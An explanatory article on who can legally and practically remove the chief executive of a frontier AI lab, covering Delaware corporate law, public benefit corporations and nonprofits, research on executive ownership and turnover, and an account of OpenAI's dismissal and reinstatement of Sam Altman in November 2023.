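# Who can remove the head of a frontier AI lab: equity, voting control and chief executives without an ownership stake

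## How a chief executive is removed, and what shares have to do with it

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. On 22 June 2023 he told a Bloomberg technology conference in San Francisco that people should not trust him, because nobody should trust any one person with such a powerful technology. He said he had no super-voting shares, which carry extra votes. "The board can fire me," he said, according to Fast Company's *Sam Altman*. "I think that's important." He had no ordinary shares either. *Sam Altman says he doesn’t need equity in $27 billion OpenAI* (Robison, 2023) reported that he had at first gone without a stake so that a majority of OpenAI's directors would be independent of the company. The board fired him five months after the conference, but he returned to the job within days.

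A corporation's board of directors appoints the chief executive and can remove them. In a company with shares, the stockholders elect the board. Many founders of technology companies own stock, and some own a special class of it with enough votes to choose the directors who supervise them. By comparison, a chief executive with no shares looks like an employee whom the board could replace at any time.

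Owning no shares makes a chief executive easier to remove only up to a point. A large block of votes makes removal very hard, but without one, the outcome still depends on who picks the directors. That may be many scattered investors who rarely act together, or the directors themselves.

### From stockholders to directors to officers

The rules that matter most here are Delaware's, since OpenAI's original nonprofit and its rival Anthropic are both Delaware corporations. Under section 141(a) of the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers*, the board manages the business of a corporation or directs those who do. The charter can provide otherwise. (The charter, formally the certificate of incorporation, is the founding document that creates the classes of stock. The bylaws are internal rules on meetings, votes and officers, and rank below it.)

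The chief executive is an officer, a senior manager who works under the board. Section 142 lets the bylaws or the board decide how the company chooses its officers and how long they serve. An officer stays until a successor takes over, or until an earlier resignation or removal. Section 142 does not specify who can remove an officer, but that power follows from the board's general authority over the business, and bylaws can state it explicitly. The 2016 bylaws of OpenAI's nonprofit, filed with California's attorney general in OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), provide that officers serve at the pleasure of the board, which may remove them with or without cause.

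A minority of the board can be enough to dismiss the chief executive. Unless the charter or bylaws set different requirements, a majority of all the directors makes a quorum, and a majority of those present decides. On a board of nine, five directors can hold a meeting and three of them can dismiss the chief executive. If all nine attend, dismissal takes five votes.

Directors must meet to dismiss a chief executive unless they all consent in writing, which Section 141(f) allows in place of a meeting. A chief executive who also sits on the board, as most do, can block a written dismissal by declining to sign it. A meeting usually requires notice. Under OpenAI's 2016 bylaws, any two directors could call one with 48 hours' notice by telephone or electronic message.

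A chief executive who is dismissed but also sits on the board remains a director, unless the bylaws tie the seat to the office. *Avoiding Tripwires*, by the law firm Thompson Hine, explains that directors of an ordinary corporation cannot remove one another, even for bad behaviour. They can call a stockholder meeting and argue for removal there. They can also ask a court to remove a director, but only one who has already been convicted of a felony connected with the job or had a judgment entered against them for disloyalty to the company.

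Stockholders ordinarily change the board at the annual election. Under the default rule in the Delaware Code's *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice*, the candidates with the most votes win, even without a majority, so an unopposed candidate can win with a single vote. The faster way is section 141(k), which lets the holders of a majority of the shares entitled to vote remove any director, or the whole board, at any time and for any reason. Because the majority is counted from all shares entitled to vote, not voting has the same effect as voting to keep the director.

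Section 228 makes this quick for anyone who holds enough votes. Unless the charter forbids it, stockholders can act by signing a written consent, with no meeting and no advance notice to anybody. The steps for a majority holder who wants a new chief executive are then:

1. Sign a consent that removes every director.
2. In the same document, elect replacements to all the empty seats.
3. Have the new directors meet and dismiss the chief executive.

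A majority holder can also run the procedure in reverse and rescue a chief executive whom the old board has just dismissed.

One of the two exceptions in Section 141(k) covers staggered boards, which divide the directors into two or three groups whose terms end in different years. Stockholders can remove these directors only for cause (roughly, serious misconduct or neglect of duty), unless the charter says otherwise. If a board has nine directors in three groups, even a holder of most of the votes would win only three seats at the first annual election and would have to wait until the second to win a majority of the board.

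The other exception covers cumulative voting, which lets stockholders cast all their votes for one candidate. A minority large enough to elect a director that way can also block that director's removal without cause. Electing one director out of nine takes just over a tenth of the votes. The exception protects a seat on the board, not the chief executive's job.

Delaware's Court of Chancery has struck down protections that companies added to make their directors harder to remove. In the 2015 VAALCO Energy case, which *Doubling Down on Plain Language* (2017) examines, Vice Chancellor Travis Laster held that a company without a staggered board or cumulative voting could not require cause for removing directors. In *Frechter v. Zier*, the court threw out a bylaw requiring more than a simple majority to remove directors, according to K&L Gates' *Chancery Court Decision, Invalidating Supermajority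 Director Removal Bylaw, Has Broad Implications* (2017).

Section 141(k) also provides that if a charter gives a class of stock the right to elect particular directors, only the holders of that class can remove those directors without cause, however many shares others hold. By default, the remaining directors elected by that class fill any vacancy among those seats. A small class of stock with almost no money behind it can therefore control a board. Anthropic built its Long-Term Benefit Trust on this idea. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, describes the original design, in which the trustees hold a class of shares with a very small financial claim and the right, in time, to elect most of the directors.

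### Why a majority owner cannot simply fire the chief executive

John Gorman could vote a majority of the stock of Westech Capital Corp., a financial services company in Austin, Texas, and wanted to remove its chief executive, Gary Salamone. In July 2014 he used a written consent to change the bylaws so that stockholders could remove any officer, with or without cause, and the board would have to "immediately implement" the removal. He then removed Salamone under the new bylaw and made himself chief executive. Salamone refused to recognise any of this and kept running the company.

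The following February Gorman tried the usual method, a board vote. He and an ally moved to dismiss Salamone at a board meeting held by telephone, but the three other participants, including Salamone, voted to adjourn before the motion came to a vote. Gorman and his ally then reconvened on another line and passed the motion by themselves.

Neither attempt worked. In *Gorman v. Salamone*, a Delaware Court of Chancery ruling, Noble (2015) found the bylaw invalid. Stockholders may use bylaws to regulate how a board makes decisions, but not to make those decisions themselves, and Noble thought it hard to imagine how a board could set a long-term strategy without control over who serves as chief executive. He also noted that stockholders could remove an officer and install another, the board could replace that officer, and the cycle could repeat indefinitely. The vote on the other telephone line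 failed because the board had at least four members, so two votes were not a majority.

Noble advised a majority stockholder in Gorman's position to "use his voting power to reconstitute the board". Gorman hadn't done that, probably because he couldn't, or not easily. A voting agreement, which can restrict how even a majority stockholder uses his votes, governed the choice of Westech's directors. The two sides had already litigated its meaning up to the Delaware Supreme Court.

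The ruling covers only bylaws. Hodgson Russ' *Gorman v. Salamone* notes that a charter can reserve the power to remove officers for stockholders if it does so expressly, and section 141(a) allows this. Anyone checking who can dismiss a particular chief executive has to read the charter before relying on the default rules.

### Money, votes and standing to sue

A founder's "stake" combines a claim on money, a number of votes and some rights to go to court. These have very different effects when a board wants to remove someone.

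A share's claim on money, which consists of dividends and part of the proceeds if someone buys the company, does not protect a chief executive from dismissal. In law, a chief executive who owns 30% of a company through non-voting shares is as easy to dismiss as one who owns nothing, though the dismissed executive keeps the shares.

Votes are what protect a job, and they need not match the money. The default in Delaware is one vote per share, but section 212(a) lets a charter give some shares more votes and others fewer. Lawyers call the result multi-class stock. (A charter can even give votes to bondholders, who own no part of the company.) Suppose that a founder holds a fraction *f* of the shares, each with *k* votes, while everyone else's shares carry one vote each. The founder's part of the vote is then

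*kf* / (*kf* + 1 − *f*).

With ten votes per share, the founder has a majority of the vote when holding more than one eleventh of the shares, or about 9.1%. At 7% of the shares, ten votes each would give the founder only 43% of the vote, and reaching 51% would take 14 votes per share.

The legal position changes with that last step, from 43% to 51%, because nobody else can outvote a founder who holds more than half the votes. A founder with less than half may well win most elections anyway, since other stockholders don't all vote. Stock exchanges treat a listed company as a "controlled company" when one holder or group has over half the votes for directors, and they excuse it from some of their rules on independent directors.

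A chief executive doesn't need shares to challenge a removal in court. Under section 225, any stockholder or director can ask the Court of Chancery to decide whether a removal was valid, and so can an officer whose own title to the job is in dispute. The court examines whether the right people made the decision in the right way. Thompson Hine recounts that in *Dalby v. Kastner*, in August 2025, the court overturned a director's removal because the stockholders who voted for it did not know how far management and the company's lawyers were behind the campaign. If a board makes that kind of mistake, a lawsuit may delay the removal, but the board can start again, because the suit can't give the chief executive a friendly majority.

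### Nonprofits: a board with nobody above it

A nonprofit corporation has no stockholders to elect its directors. Delaware applies its ordinary rules on boards to such a corporation unless the charter departs from them, and the statute's references to stockholders are read as references to members. The founding documents determine who the members are.

OpenAI started out this way. Its 2015 charter ruled out stock and, explicitly, members. Its January 2016 bylaws then made the sitting directors the members. The two documents are not quite consistent, but under either one, nobody outside the board had a vote. The directors elected the board every year, and only they could amend the bylaws.

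A director has less legal security in an organization where the directors are also the members than in a company with stockholders. In an ordinary corporation, the other directors can dismiss a chief executive who sits on the board, but they can't remove that person as a director. Under OpenAI's 2016 bylaws they could do both, because as members they had the exclusive right to remove a director, with or without cause. They could remove a director without notice if a majority signed a written consent, whereas dismissing an officer required either a meeting or unanimous consent.

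On the other hand, if most of the directors are content with the chief executive, no one else can vote that person out. Altman made a similar point on the Lex Fridman Podcast in March 2024 (*Transcript for Sam Altman*). He said that most boards answer to shareholders, while those of nonprofits "don't really answer to anyone but themselves" unless somebody adds other rules.

The nearest thing a charity has to an outside supervisor is the state attorney general, who is concerned with its charitable purpose. OpenAI's charter irrevocably dedicated its property to its stated purposes and barred any of its income from privately benefiting directors or officers. The nonprofit had to register with California's attorney general and file financial reports every year. In Delaware, anyone who asks the Court of Chancery to appoint a custodian for a deadlocked charity must send the attorney general a copy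 of the request within a week. An attorney general can investigate and sue, which may frighten a board into acting, but cannot vote out directors because the chief executive is doing a poor job.

### Public benefit corporations: other duties, the same votes

Several AI companies have chosen to be public benefit corporations (PBCs), which are for-profit companies with stockholders. Section 362 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires a PBC's charter to name at least one specific public benefit. Section 365 requires the directors to balance that benefit, the stockholders' financial interests and the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct.

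PBC status does not change the rules on removal. Section 361 applies ordinary corporate law to a PBC except where the special PBC provisions differ, and those provisions don't cover electing directors or dismissing officers. Stockholders still elect the board, and the board still chooses the chief executive. A founder with most of the votes is therefore as secure in a PBC as in an ordinary corporation.

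PBC status does change the reasons a board can give for its decisions. In July 2026 the Court of Chancery ruled on a financing that let two lenders raise their combined holding in MPower Financing, a PBC short of cash, from about 25% of the common stock to nearly 85%. Directors of an ordinary company who hand over control like that must seek the best price for stockholders. The court held that PBC directors do not have to, because a duty to consider only price contradicts their duty to balance stockholders' interests with others (Greco and Guarnera, 2026, *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*). It dismissed the claims under section 365(b), which protects a balancing decision if the directors were informed and disinterested and some person of sound judgment would approve it.

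If the board of a PBC dismissed a commercially brilliant chief executive for neglecting the stated public benefit, the stockholders might lose a lot of money. On the reasoning of the MPower case, they would struggle to win damages from the directors, although that case was about a financing and no court seems to have tested the point on a dismissal. A lawyer might caution against making too much of the difference between a PBC and an ordinary corporation, since courts are slow to second-guess any board's honest choice of chief executive, and Greco and Guarnera describe section 365(b) as working like the business judgment rule.

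The intended beneficiaries of a PBC have no power here either, because its directors owe them no duty that they could enforce. Only stockholders can sue over the balancing requirement, and under section 367 they must together hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth of stock if that is less. In a private company worth $100 billion, 2% of the shares is worth $2 billion, so small holders who believe that a chief executive has abandoned the mission will seldom be able to sue.

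### Contracts and severance

A chief executive's employment contract may promise a payment on dismissal. OpenAI's 2016 bylaws allow for this by making the board's power to remove an officer "subject to the rights, if any" under such a contract. Those rights are normally to money. If a contract promises $40 million for dismissal without cause, the board can dismiss the chief executive and pay the $40 million. A large enough sum may make directors hesitate, particularly at a company short of cash, but it doesn't reduce their power to dismiss.

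A chief executive can also remain in office after their employment contract ends. Gorman alleged that Salamone's employment contract at Westech had expired, but Salamone remained in office because nobody had validly elected a successor, and under section 142 an officer stays until a successor is elected.

### Three invented leaders

Three hypothetical companies each have a nine-member board that includes the chief executive as a voting member. None of the boards is staggered, the charters allow action by written consent, and the default rules apply.

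Alder founded a company that now has 100 million shares, and still owns 7 million of them. Each of Alder's shares has 14 votes, which makes 98 million votes, and the other 93 million shares have one vote each. Alder therefore has just over 51% of the 191 million votes.

Birch also runs a company with 100 million shares, one vote each, and owns none of them. Thousands of investors hold the stock, and none has more than a few per cent.

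Cole runs a nonprofit and owns nothing, because there is nothing to own. The directors elect each other, under bylaws like OpenAI's from 2016.

| | Who can dismiss the chief executive | Who can overrule the board |
|---|---|---|
| Alder | Five of nine directors, if all attend | Alder alone, by signing a consent that replaces the board |
| Birch | Five of nine directors, if all attend | Holders of more than 50 million shares at any time, or whoever wins at least five seats at the annual election |
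| Cole | Five of nine directors, if all attend | Nobody outside the board |

The middle column is the same for everyone. All three leaders could truthfully tell a conference that the board can fire them.

The statement is true for Alder, but it makes almost no practical difference. Alder can remove the five directors that same evening, and a new board can reinstate the old chief executive by morning. Even if every other stockholder objected, they would have only 93 million votes, and removing even one director takes more than 95.5 million. Alder's position weakens only if Alder sells shares or if the charter reserves some seats for another class of stock.

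Birch has no such defence. If the directors dismiss Birch, the decision will probably stand, because reversing it would mean organising thousands of unconnected shareholders. The same difficulty helps Birch when the directors are friendly. Removing them mid-term takes more than 50 million votes, since shares that aren't voted effectively count against removal. At an annual election with a turnout of 80 million votes and one challenger for each seat, just over 40 million would be enough, but someone would have to find the challengers and pay for the campaign.

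Cole's security depends entirely on the other directors. With all nine directors present, Cole and four allies can defeat any motion to dismiss, and outsiders have no annual meeting at which to replace those allies. If one ally defects, Cole can lose the job and the board seat together, with no stockholders to appeal to. Knowing that Cole owns no shares is little help in predicting which will happen. It is more useful to know who proposed the last few directors and whether Cole had a say in it.

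### When a lawful dismissal does not last

All of this concerns the legal power to remove a chief executive, which is the right under statute, charter and bylaws to end their tenure. Practical power is the ability to make the dismissal last when staff, investors, business partners and the person dismissed all push back. In the March 2024 interview, Altman said the board had been legally able to fire him but "in practice, it didn't quite work", which he called a kind of governance failure. He added that it had become harder to look anyone in the eye and say that the board could just fire him.

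Practical power hardly matters for a leader like Alder, because shareholders can already use their votes to reverse a removal lawfully. It matters most for a leader like Cole, because nobody outside Cole's board can overrule it, and people who want Cole back have to change the directors' minds. Employees can threaten to leave together, investors can hold back money the organisation needs, and a partner can offer to hire Cole and anyone who wants to follow. None of this requires them to have a vote or Cole to own shares. The strength of that pressure depends on how badly the organisation needs those people, which can't be determined from the charter and bylaws.

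## What research on ordinary companies shows about ownership and dismissal

Economists have two theories about how owning shares affects a manager. The alignment theory, which goes back to Michael Jensen and William Meckling in 1976, holds that shares give a manager more reason to act in the other stockholders' interest. A chief executive who wastes $10 million of company money on a needless jet personally loses $500,000 with a 5% stake, but nothing without a stake. The entrenchment theory holds that a large enough stake protects the manager's job from the other stockholders, because it brings votes and influence.

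Both theories predict that a leader with no stake will lose the job more often than a leader with a large one. Under the alignment theory, a leader without a stake wastes more, which gives the board more occasions to step in. Under the entrenchment theory, that leader has no votes to stop the board. To tell the two theories apart, researchers have to compare executives whose companies performed equally well. If shares only made managers work harder, owners and non-owners with the same results should leave at about the same rate.

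Votes are only one source of entrenchment, as Morck, Shleifer and Vishny (1988) noted in *Management Ownership and Market Valuation*. A manager with a small stake can be just as hard to remove because of long service, status as a founder "or even personality". A manager with many shares may still be vulnerable if the company has a large outside stockholder or an active group of outside directors.

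### Larger stakes and fewer departures

*Ownership structure and top executive turnover* (Denis, Denis and Sarin, 1997) found that, among companies with similar stock returns, the top executive was less likely to leave where officers and directors owned more of the stock, and more likely to leave where an outsider held a large block. Poor returns also raised the chance of a departure by less when insiders owned more. *CEO Tenure, Performance and Turnover in S&P 500 Companies* (Coates and Kraakman, 2010) reports that the sample came from companies covered by the investment publisher Value Line in the late 1980s, and that the cutoff for both insiders and outsiders was a 5% stake.

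This favours the entrenchment theory, since equal performance did not bring an equal risk of being replaced. But Denis and her colleagues counted every change of top executive, including ordinary retirements, and they measured the combined stake of all officers and directors. A chief executive with no shares whose fellow directors owned 20% would count as working at a high-ownership company. The result is therefore better evidence about the group's combined stake than about the chief executive's own.

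They also found an unusually high number of takeover bids and other contests for control in the year before an executive left, and concluded that ownership affects executive turnover partly through such threats. Insiders with a large block of shares can refuse to sell to a bidder who would replace the management. Morck and colleagues cite a 1979 finding that no company in which insiders owned over 30% had ever been acquired in a hostile takeover.

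Coates and Kraakman studied chief executives' stakes in S&P 500 companies between 1992 and 2004. Those who owned 1% or more had much longer median tenures than those who owned less. A 1% stake carries far too few votes to choose a board, so voting power can hardly explain the gap. The two groups differed in so many other ways that Coates and Kraakman treated them as separate populations and mostly studied those with smaller stakes.

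### From alignment to entrenchment

Morck and colleagues tested the two theories using data on company value, and their paper has no data on dismissals. For 371 companies in the 1980 Fortune 500, they added up the shares that each board owned. The median board owned 3.4% of its company. They measured value by Tobin's Q, a company's market value divided by the cost of replacing its physical assets. A high Q can mean good managers, but it can also mean a monopoly or valuable patents. Their regressions adjusted for industry, size, debt, and spending on research and advertising.

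The relationship changed direction twice:

| Board's combined stake | Change in Q for each extra percentage point |
|---|---|
| 0% to 5% | +0.062 |
| 5% to 25% | −0.016 |
| Over 25% | +0.008 |

As board ownership rises from 0% to 5%, Q rises by 0.062 per percentage point, or about 0.31 in total, which is large against an average of 0.85. From 5% to 25%, Q falls by 0.016 per point, or about 0.32 in total, so a company whose board owned 25% was worth roughly as much, relative to its assets, as one whose board owned almost nothing. Morck and colleagues suggest that alignment operates at every level of ownership, but that entrenchment outweighs it between 5% and 25%. Above 25%, managers may already be about as secure as they can get, so further ownership brings only the benefit of alignment.

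They were fairly sceptical of their own explanation. They had chosen the turning points at 5% and 25% largely because those fitted the data best. The rise below 5% looked too steep for incentives alone to produce, and successful companies may simply give their managers more stock. They also doubted that managers' votes caused the fall above 5%, since a stake of 5% to 10% probably can't win a contested election. It seemed more likely that managers with bigger stakes also tended to have other protections, such as being the founder or having a board full of insiders.

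Among companies incorporated before 1950, those with a member of the founding family as one of the top two officers had a Tobin's Q 0.147 lower than the others, even after adjusting for the board's stake. Among younger companies, those with a family member in one of these posts had a Q 0.467 higher. Perhaps founders add value early on but become hard to remove later, when they (or their children) contribute less.

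Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2008), in *Managerial Ownership Dynamics and Firm Value*, followed changes in ownership at American companies from 1988 to 2003, which avoids some of the problems of comparing different companies in a single year. Large increases in managers' holdings raised Tobin's Q, and the effect came from officers' shares rather than directors'. But they found no evidence that large decreases lowered it. If managers needed a stake to run a company well, its value should fall when they sell most of their shares, so the finding weakens the case that a chief executive without shares must run a company badly.

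### How reluctant boards are to fire anyone

Boards seldom fire chief executives. The Fiscal Times' *The Cost of Entrenchment* (2011) quotes the finance professor Lucian Taylor as saying that about 2% of Fortune 500 chief executives are fired each year, and that nobody had a benchmark for judging whether this was too few. Taylor's *Why are CEOs Rarely Fired?* (2010) develops such a benchmark.

In Taylor's model, a board starts out unsure how good its chief executive is and learns from the company's profits. Firing has a cost, so the board acts only when its opinion of the chief executive falls low enough to justify that cost. Taylor then asked how high the cost must be for the model's boards to fire as rarely as real ones do.

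Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new chief executive would add $120 million to a company's value, and that severance and the search for a successor would cost $20 million. A board that cared only about stockholders would replace the current chief executive. If boards in this position regularly don't, they are behaving as if firing cost at least $100 million more than it actually costs stockholders.

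Taylor found that the average board behaves as if replacing the chief executive costs stockholders at least $200 million. He attributes most of this to entrenchment and only a small part to real costs such as severance. His model predicts that stockholder value would rise by 3% without the perceived cost. Most chief executives of large companies own only a small part of the company, so boards' reluctance to dismiss them can't depend on their having the votes to defeat the board. This probably makes it the most relevant finding here for a leader who owns no equity.

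The $200 million estimate depends on the firing rate the model has to match, which is hard to measure because companies have good reasons to disguise a firing as a retirement. In *Performance-induced CEO turnover*, Jenter and Lewellen (2020) estimated how many departures would not have happened if the company had done well, so they did not have to decide which ones were forced.

Their simpler method assumes that departures in the best-performing tenth of companies have nothing to do with bad performance. If *P* is the yearly chance of a departure at some lower level of performance, and *P₀* is the chance in the top tenth, the chance of a performance-induced departure is

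(*P* − *P₀*) / (1 − *P₀*).

In the worst-performing tenth, 18.7% of chief executives left each year, against 7.7% in the best. The estimated rate of performance-induced departures in the worst tenth is therefore (0.187 − 0.077) / (1 − 0.077), or about 12%, where the denominator adjusts for people who would have left that year anyway. By this method, 38% of the 2,727 departures in the sample between 1993 and 2011 were performance-induced. A second method, which allows for some such departures even in the best-performing tenth, puts the share at 55%. Earlier researchers had usually classed between 13% and 21% of departures as forced.

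So boards may be more willing to dismiss chief executives than Taylor's figure implies. It is hard to tell how much more, because if a chief executive gives up after three bad years without any pressure from the board, the departure still counts as performance-induced.

The new measure also changes the picture for founders. Jenter and Lewellen treated whoever was chief executive when a company first appeared in the standard financial databases as its founder, which is a rough proxy. Their estimated yearly rates were:

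| | Founders | Other chief executives |
|---|---|---|
| All departures | 11.1% | 12.9% |
| Classed as forced | 2.5% | 3.1% |
| Performance-induced | 7.9% | 6.9% |
| Unrelated to performance | 3.4% | 6.3% |

Founders appear slightly less likely than other chief executives to be openly forced out. They appear slightly more likely to have a performance-induced departure, but that difference is small and could easily be due to chance. The main difference is that founders rarely leave while the company is doing well, perhaps because they don't want to retire or because boards find it hard to remove them for anything except bad results.

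Boards also seem to be lenient with successful chief executives after a scandal. Accounting fraud, restated accounts and similar misconduct raised the estimated yearly chance of a performance-induced departure from 6.2% to 16.5%, but Jenter and Lewellen found no significant rise in departures when performance was very high. Dismissing a chief executive for dishonesty while the company is performing very well would be unusual, whether or not that person owns shares.

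### Founders of start-ups

A large stake can give little protection to a start-up founder who has given up control of the board. In *The Founder's Dilemma* (2008), Noam Wasserman examined 212 American start-ups and found that half of the founders were no longer chief executive by the time the company was three years old. Fewer than a quarter were still in charge when their company went public. Many of the replaced founders still owned a lot of stock, but investors had taken seats on the board in return for their money.

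Wasserman describes founders as choosing between being rich and being king. A founder who needs capital and experienced colleagues must usually give up shares and board seats to get them. A founder who refuses stays in charge, but the business may be much smaller. In *The Throne vs. the Kingdom* (2017), he compared 6,130 start-ups and found that each additional level of founder control, meaning the chief executive's job or control of the board, was associated with a valuation 17% to 22% lower. This doesn't prove that founder control lowers valuations, because founders of weak companies may keep control only because no investor wants it.

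*Founder Replacement and Startup Performance* (2018), by Michael Ewens and Matt Marx, found that replacing a founder improved a start-up's performance. In a simple comparison, start-ups that replaced a founder did worse than those that didn't, but that may be because investors step in when a company is already in trouble. To address this problem, Ewens and Marx used changes that 14 American states made to their laws on non-compete agreements, which restrict employees from joining a rival. These changes altered the supply of outside executives for reasons unrelated to how any one start-up was doing, and the finding is based only on the replacements that this shift in supply explains. It applies to companies with venture capitalists on the board, who have money at stake, experience in replacing founders and a list of candidates.

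### Leaders whom the samples leave out

Apart from the work of Ewens and Marx, hardly any of this evidence is close to experimental. Nobody assigns stakes to chief executives at random, and ownership may be a result of job security as much as a cause of it. An executive who stays for twenty years can accumulate stock throughout, while a new successor may own almost none. *Ownership and Board Structures in Publicly Traded Corporations* (1998), which covers 583 companies from 1983 to 1992, reports that large changes in ownership are strongly related to changes of top executive. Fahlenbrach and Stulz found that managers tend to sell heavily when their companies are doing well, so a small stake can also be a sign that the company has done well.

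Most of these studies also count shares without separating financial stakes from voting rights, so they can't show which of the two protects the executive. Morck and colleagues cite a 1985 study of 45 companies with multi-class stock in which top managers held a median of 56.9% of the votes but only 24% of the financial stake. Treating those managers as 24% owners would badly understate how secure they were.

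Almost all of the sampled leaders owned some stock. The group with the lowest ownership in Morck and colleagues' data consists of 46 companies where no director held more than 0.2%. These were by far the largest companies in the sample, so even a stake that small could be worth millions of dollars, and their low average Q may have had more to do with size than with ownership. The typical chief executive in this literature resembles Birch, the invented leader with no shares and thousands of scattered stockholders, but has a little stock and a good deal of pay that depends on its price.

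Private companies resemble most AI labs in their early years more closely than listed companies do. *CEO Turnover–Performance Sensitivity in Private Firms* (Gao, Harford and Li, 2017) compared listed American companies with large private ones. The private companies changed chief executives less often, and poor performance increased the likelihood of a change by less. After a change, performance improved more at the private companies, adjusting for earlier performance. Their boards may have been more patient or better at timing the change, but their chief executives were safer on average for reasons beyond the size of their personal stakes.

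None of these samples includes nonprofit leaders like Cole, and the closest research, on companies owned by foundations, concerns a different arrangement. Denis and her colleagues found that executives left more often where an outsider held a large block of shares, and that contests for control often came before a departure. Cole's nonprofit has no shares or votes that an outsider could buy. Long service, a founder's reputation and directors' dislike of firing someone they know can still protect Cole. Cole may therefore be harder to remove than a listed company's chief executive with equally few shares.

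## OpenAI in November 2023: a dismissal reversed in days

In November 2023 OpenAI resembled Cole's nonprofit, except that it controlled a business worth tens of billions of dollars. The directors elected each other, and no stockholder could overrule them. On Friday 17 November they dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. By late Tuesday they had agreed to reinstate him, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him were giving up their seats.

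### A charity in charge of a business

OpenAI started as a nonprofit charity in 2015 and created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to take investors' money and give employees equity. The subsidiary was a chain of limited liability companies, which have operating agreements instead of charters and bylaws. An operating agreement can let a single "manager" run the company. Employees held their equity through a company called Aestas. Its manager was OpenAI GP, which the nonprofit controlled.

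The operating agreement of Aestas, LLC (2023) warns on its first page that the duty to the nonprofit's mission comes before any obligation to make a profit, and that the company may never make one. Altman signed it as chief executive of OpenAI GP, for the manager and, under a power of attorney, for the members.

Investors also accepted a limit on their returns, which is why people called OpenAI a "capped-profit" company. Luciano-Adams (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*, reports that a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board put Microsoft's target at $92 billion on a total investment of $13 billion, rising 20% a year from 2025. Any profit left after all investors had reached their targets was to go to the nonprofit.

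None of this money bought a vote on the nonprofit's board. Three days after the dismissal, Confino (2023) wrote in Fortune that Microsoft was backing OpenAI with billions of dollars but couldn't tell it what to do. The legal scholars Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz (2024) argue that the structure was designed to put the nonprofit's charitable purposes first. A majority of the nonprofit's board could decide who ran the whole group.

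The article *Non-profit motives* lists that board's six members as of November 2023. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, its president and the board's chair; and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The other three were independent: Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University.

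Under OpenAI's 2016 bylaws, dismissing an officer required four of these six votes at a fully attended meeting, and removing a director also required four. The directors may have amended those bylaws by 2023, but the thresholds seem to have stayed the same. *Non-profit motives* also says that a majority of directors could remove a board member. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025 to make it harder to fire* (2026) summarises an analysis by David Schizer, a Columbia law professor and expert witness for Elon Musk in his lawsuit against OpenAI. According to that analysis, a simple majority of the nonprofit's board could dismiss the chief executive until October 2025.

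Under the 2016 rules, four directors could also act without warning the other two. A majority could remove directors by written consent, so the four could first remove Altman and Brockman from the board. As the only remaining directors, they could then dismiss Altman as chief executive by a second written consent, which had to be unanimous. Public accounts give the vote as 4–0 but don't establish whether the directors used this route.

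### How a majority formed

The three independent directors made up half the board and needed one more vote to remove Altman, which Sutskever gave them. He testified about this under oath in October 2025 in Musk's lawsuit. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year, but it had not been feasible. He was waiting until "the majority of the board is not obviously friendly with Sam". Several directors then left in quick succession, for reasons he could not remember, which created that majority.

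The independent directors, most likely through D'Angelo, asked Sutskever for supporting evidence. He sent them a 52-page memo whose first page accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other. Most or all of the screenshots in it came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He kept it from Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, he would "find a way to make them disappear". Sutskever later sent the directors a similar memo about Brockman.

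His fear was reasonable, because Altman needed to win over only one of the four directors to keep his job. The directors' own seats were also at risk. In October 2023 Toner had published an article that, as Sutskever recalled, criticised OpenAI and praised its rival Anthropic. Sutskever thought this close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director, discussed it with Altman, and at one point supported removing her or asking her to leave. Within weeks, Sutskever and Toner both voted to remove Altman.

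### From Friday to Tuesday

The board gave one reason for the dismissal in its statement of 17 November (OpenAI, 2023). After a "deliberative review process", it had concluded that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which made it harder for the board to do its job. It gave no examples. The board named Murati interim chief executive and announced that Brockman would no longer be chair but would remain an employee.

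Brockman quit that afternoon, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Leadership Shakeup as President Quits After CEO Sam Altman’s Removal* (2023). Three more people had left by the evening, including the director of research, Jakub Pachocki (SiliconANGLE, *AI coup*, 2023). McCauley later testified that the directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman calling employees to say there had been "an evil coup", according to Piedmont Exedra.

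On Saturday Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had lawyers draw up the paperwork for a new company that could employ Altman, Brockman and anyone who followed them. Sutskever testified that Anthropic, meanwhile, proposed to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership, though he didn't know which side had approached the other first. He joined a call with Anthropic's leaders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei. He was very unhappy about the merger idea, but his fellow directors were "a lot more supportive". Anthropic raised practical obstacles and the talks ended almost at once. The board also discussed making Dario Amodei chief executive of OpenAI, which Toner called "an option worth considering", according to Lopatto's (2026) trial coverage for The Verge.

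On Sunday night the board replaced Murati with a second interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch. Nadella announced within hours that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI team at Microsoft. On Monday OpenAI's employees published a letter threatening to join them there unless the directors resigned and reinstated both men. By most press counts, more than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed. Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman three days earlier, also signed.

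During these days the executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that it would be consistent with the mission.

Late on Tuesday 21 November OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return as chief executive, though he did not yet regain his board seat. D'Angelo was the only director who kept his seat (Rose Law Group Reporter, *Sam Altman reinstated as OpenAI’s chief executive*, 2023). The other two seats went to Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, who became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary.

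Altman and other insiders asked Nadella what he thought of possible directors. GeekWire reports that he objected to Diane Greene, who had run Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. He also suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, who joined the board the following March. Nadella said the board could have ignored him. Legally it could have, because Microsoft had no vote, but Microsoft had just offered to hire OpenAI's entire staff.

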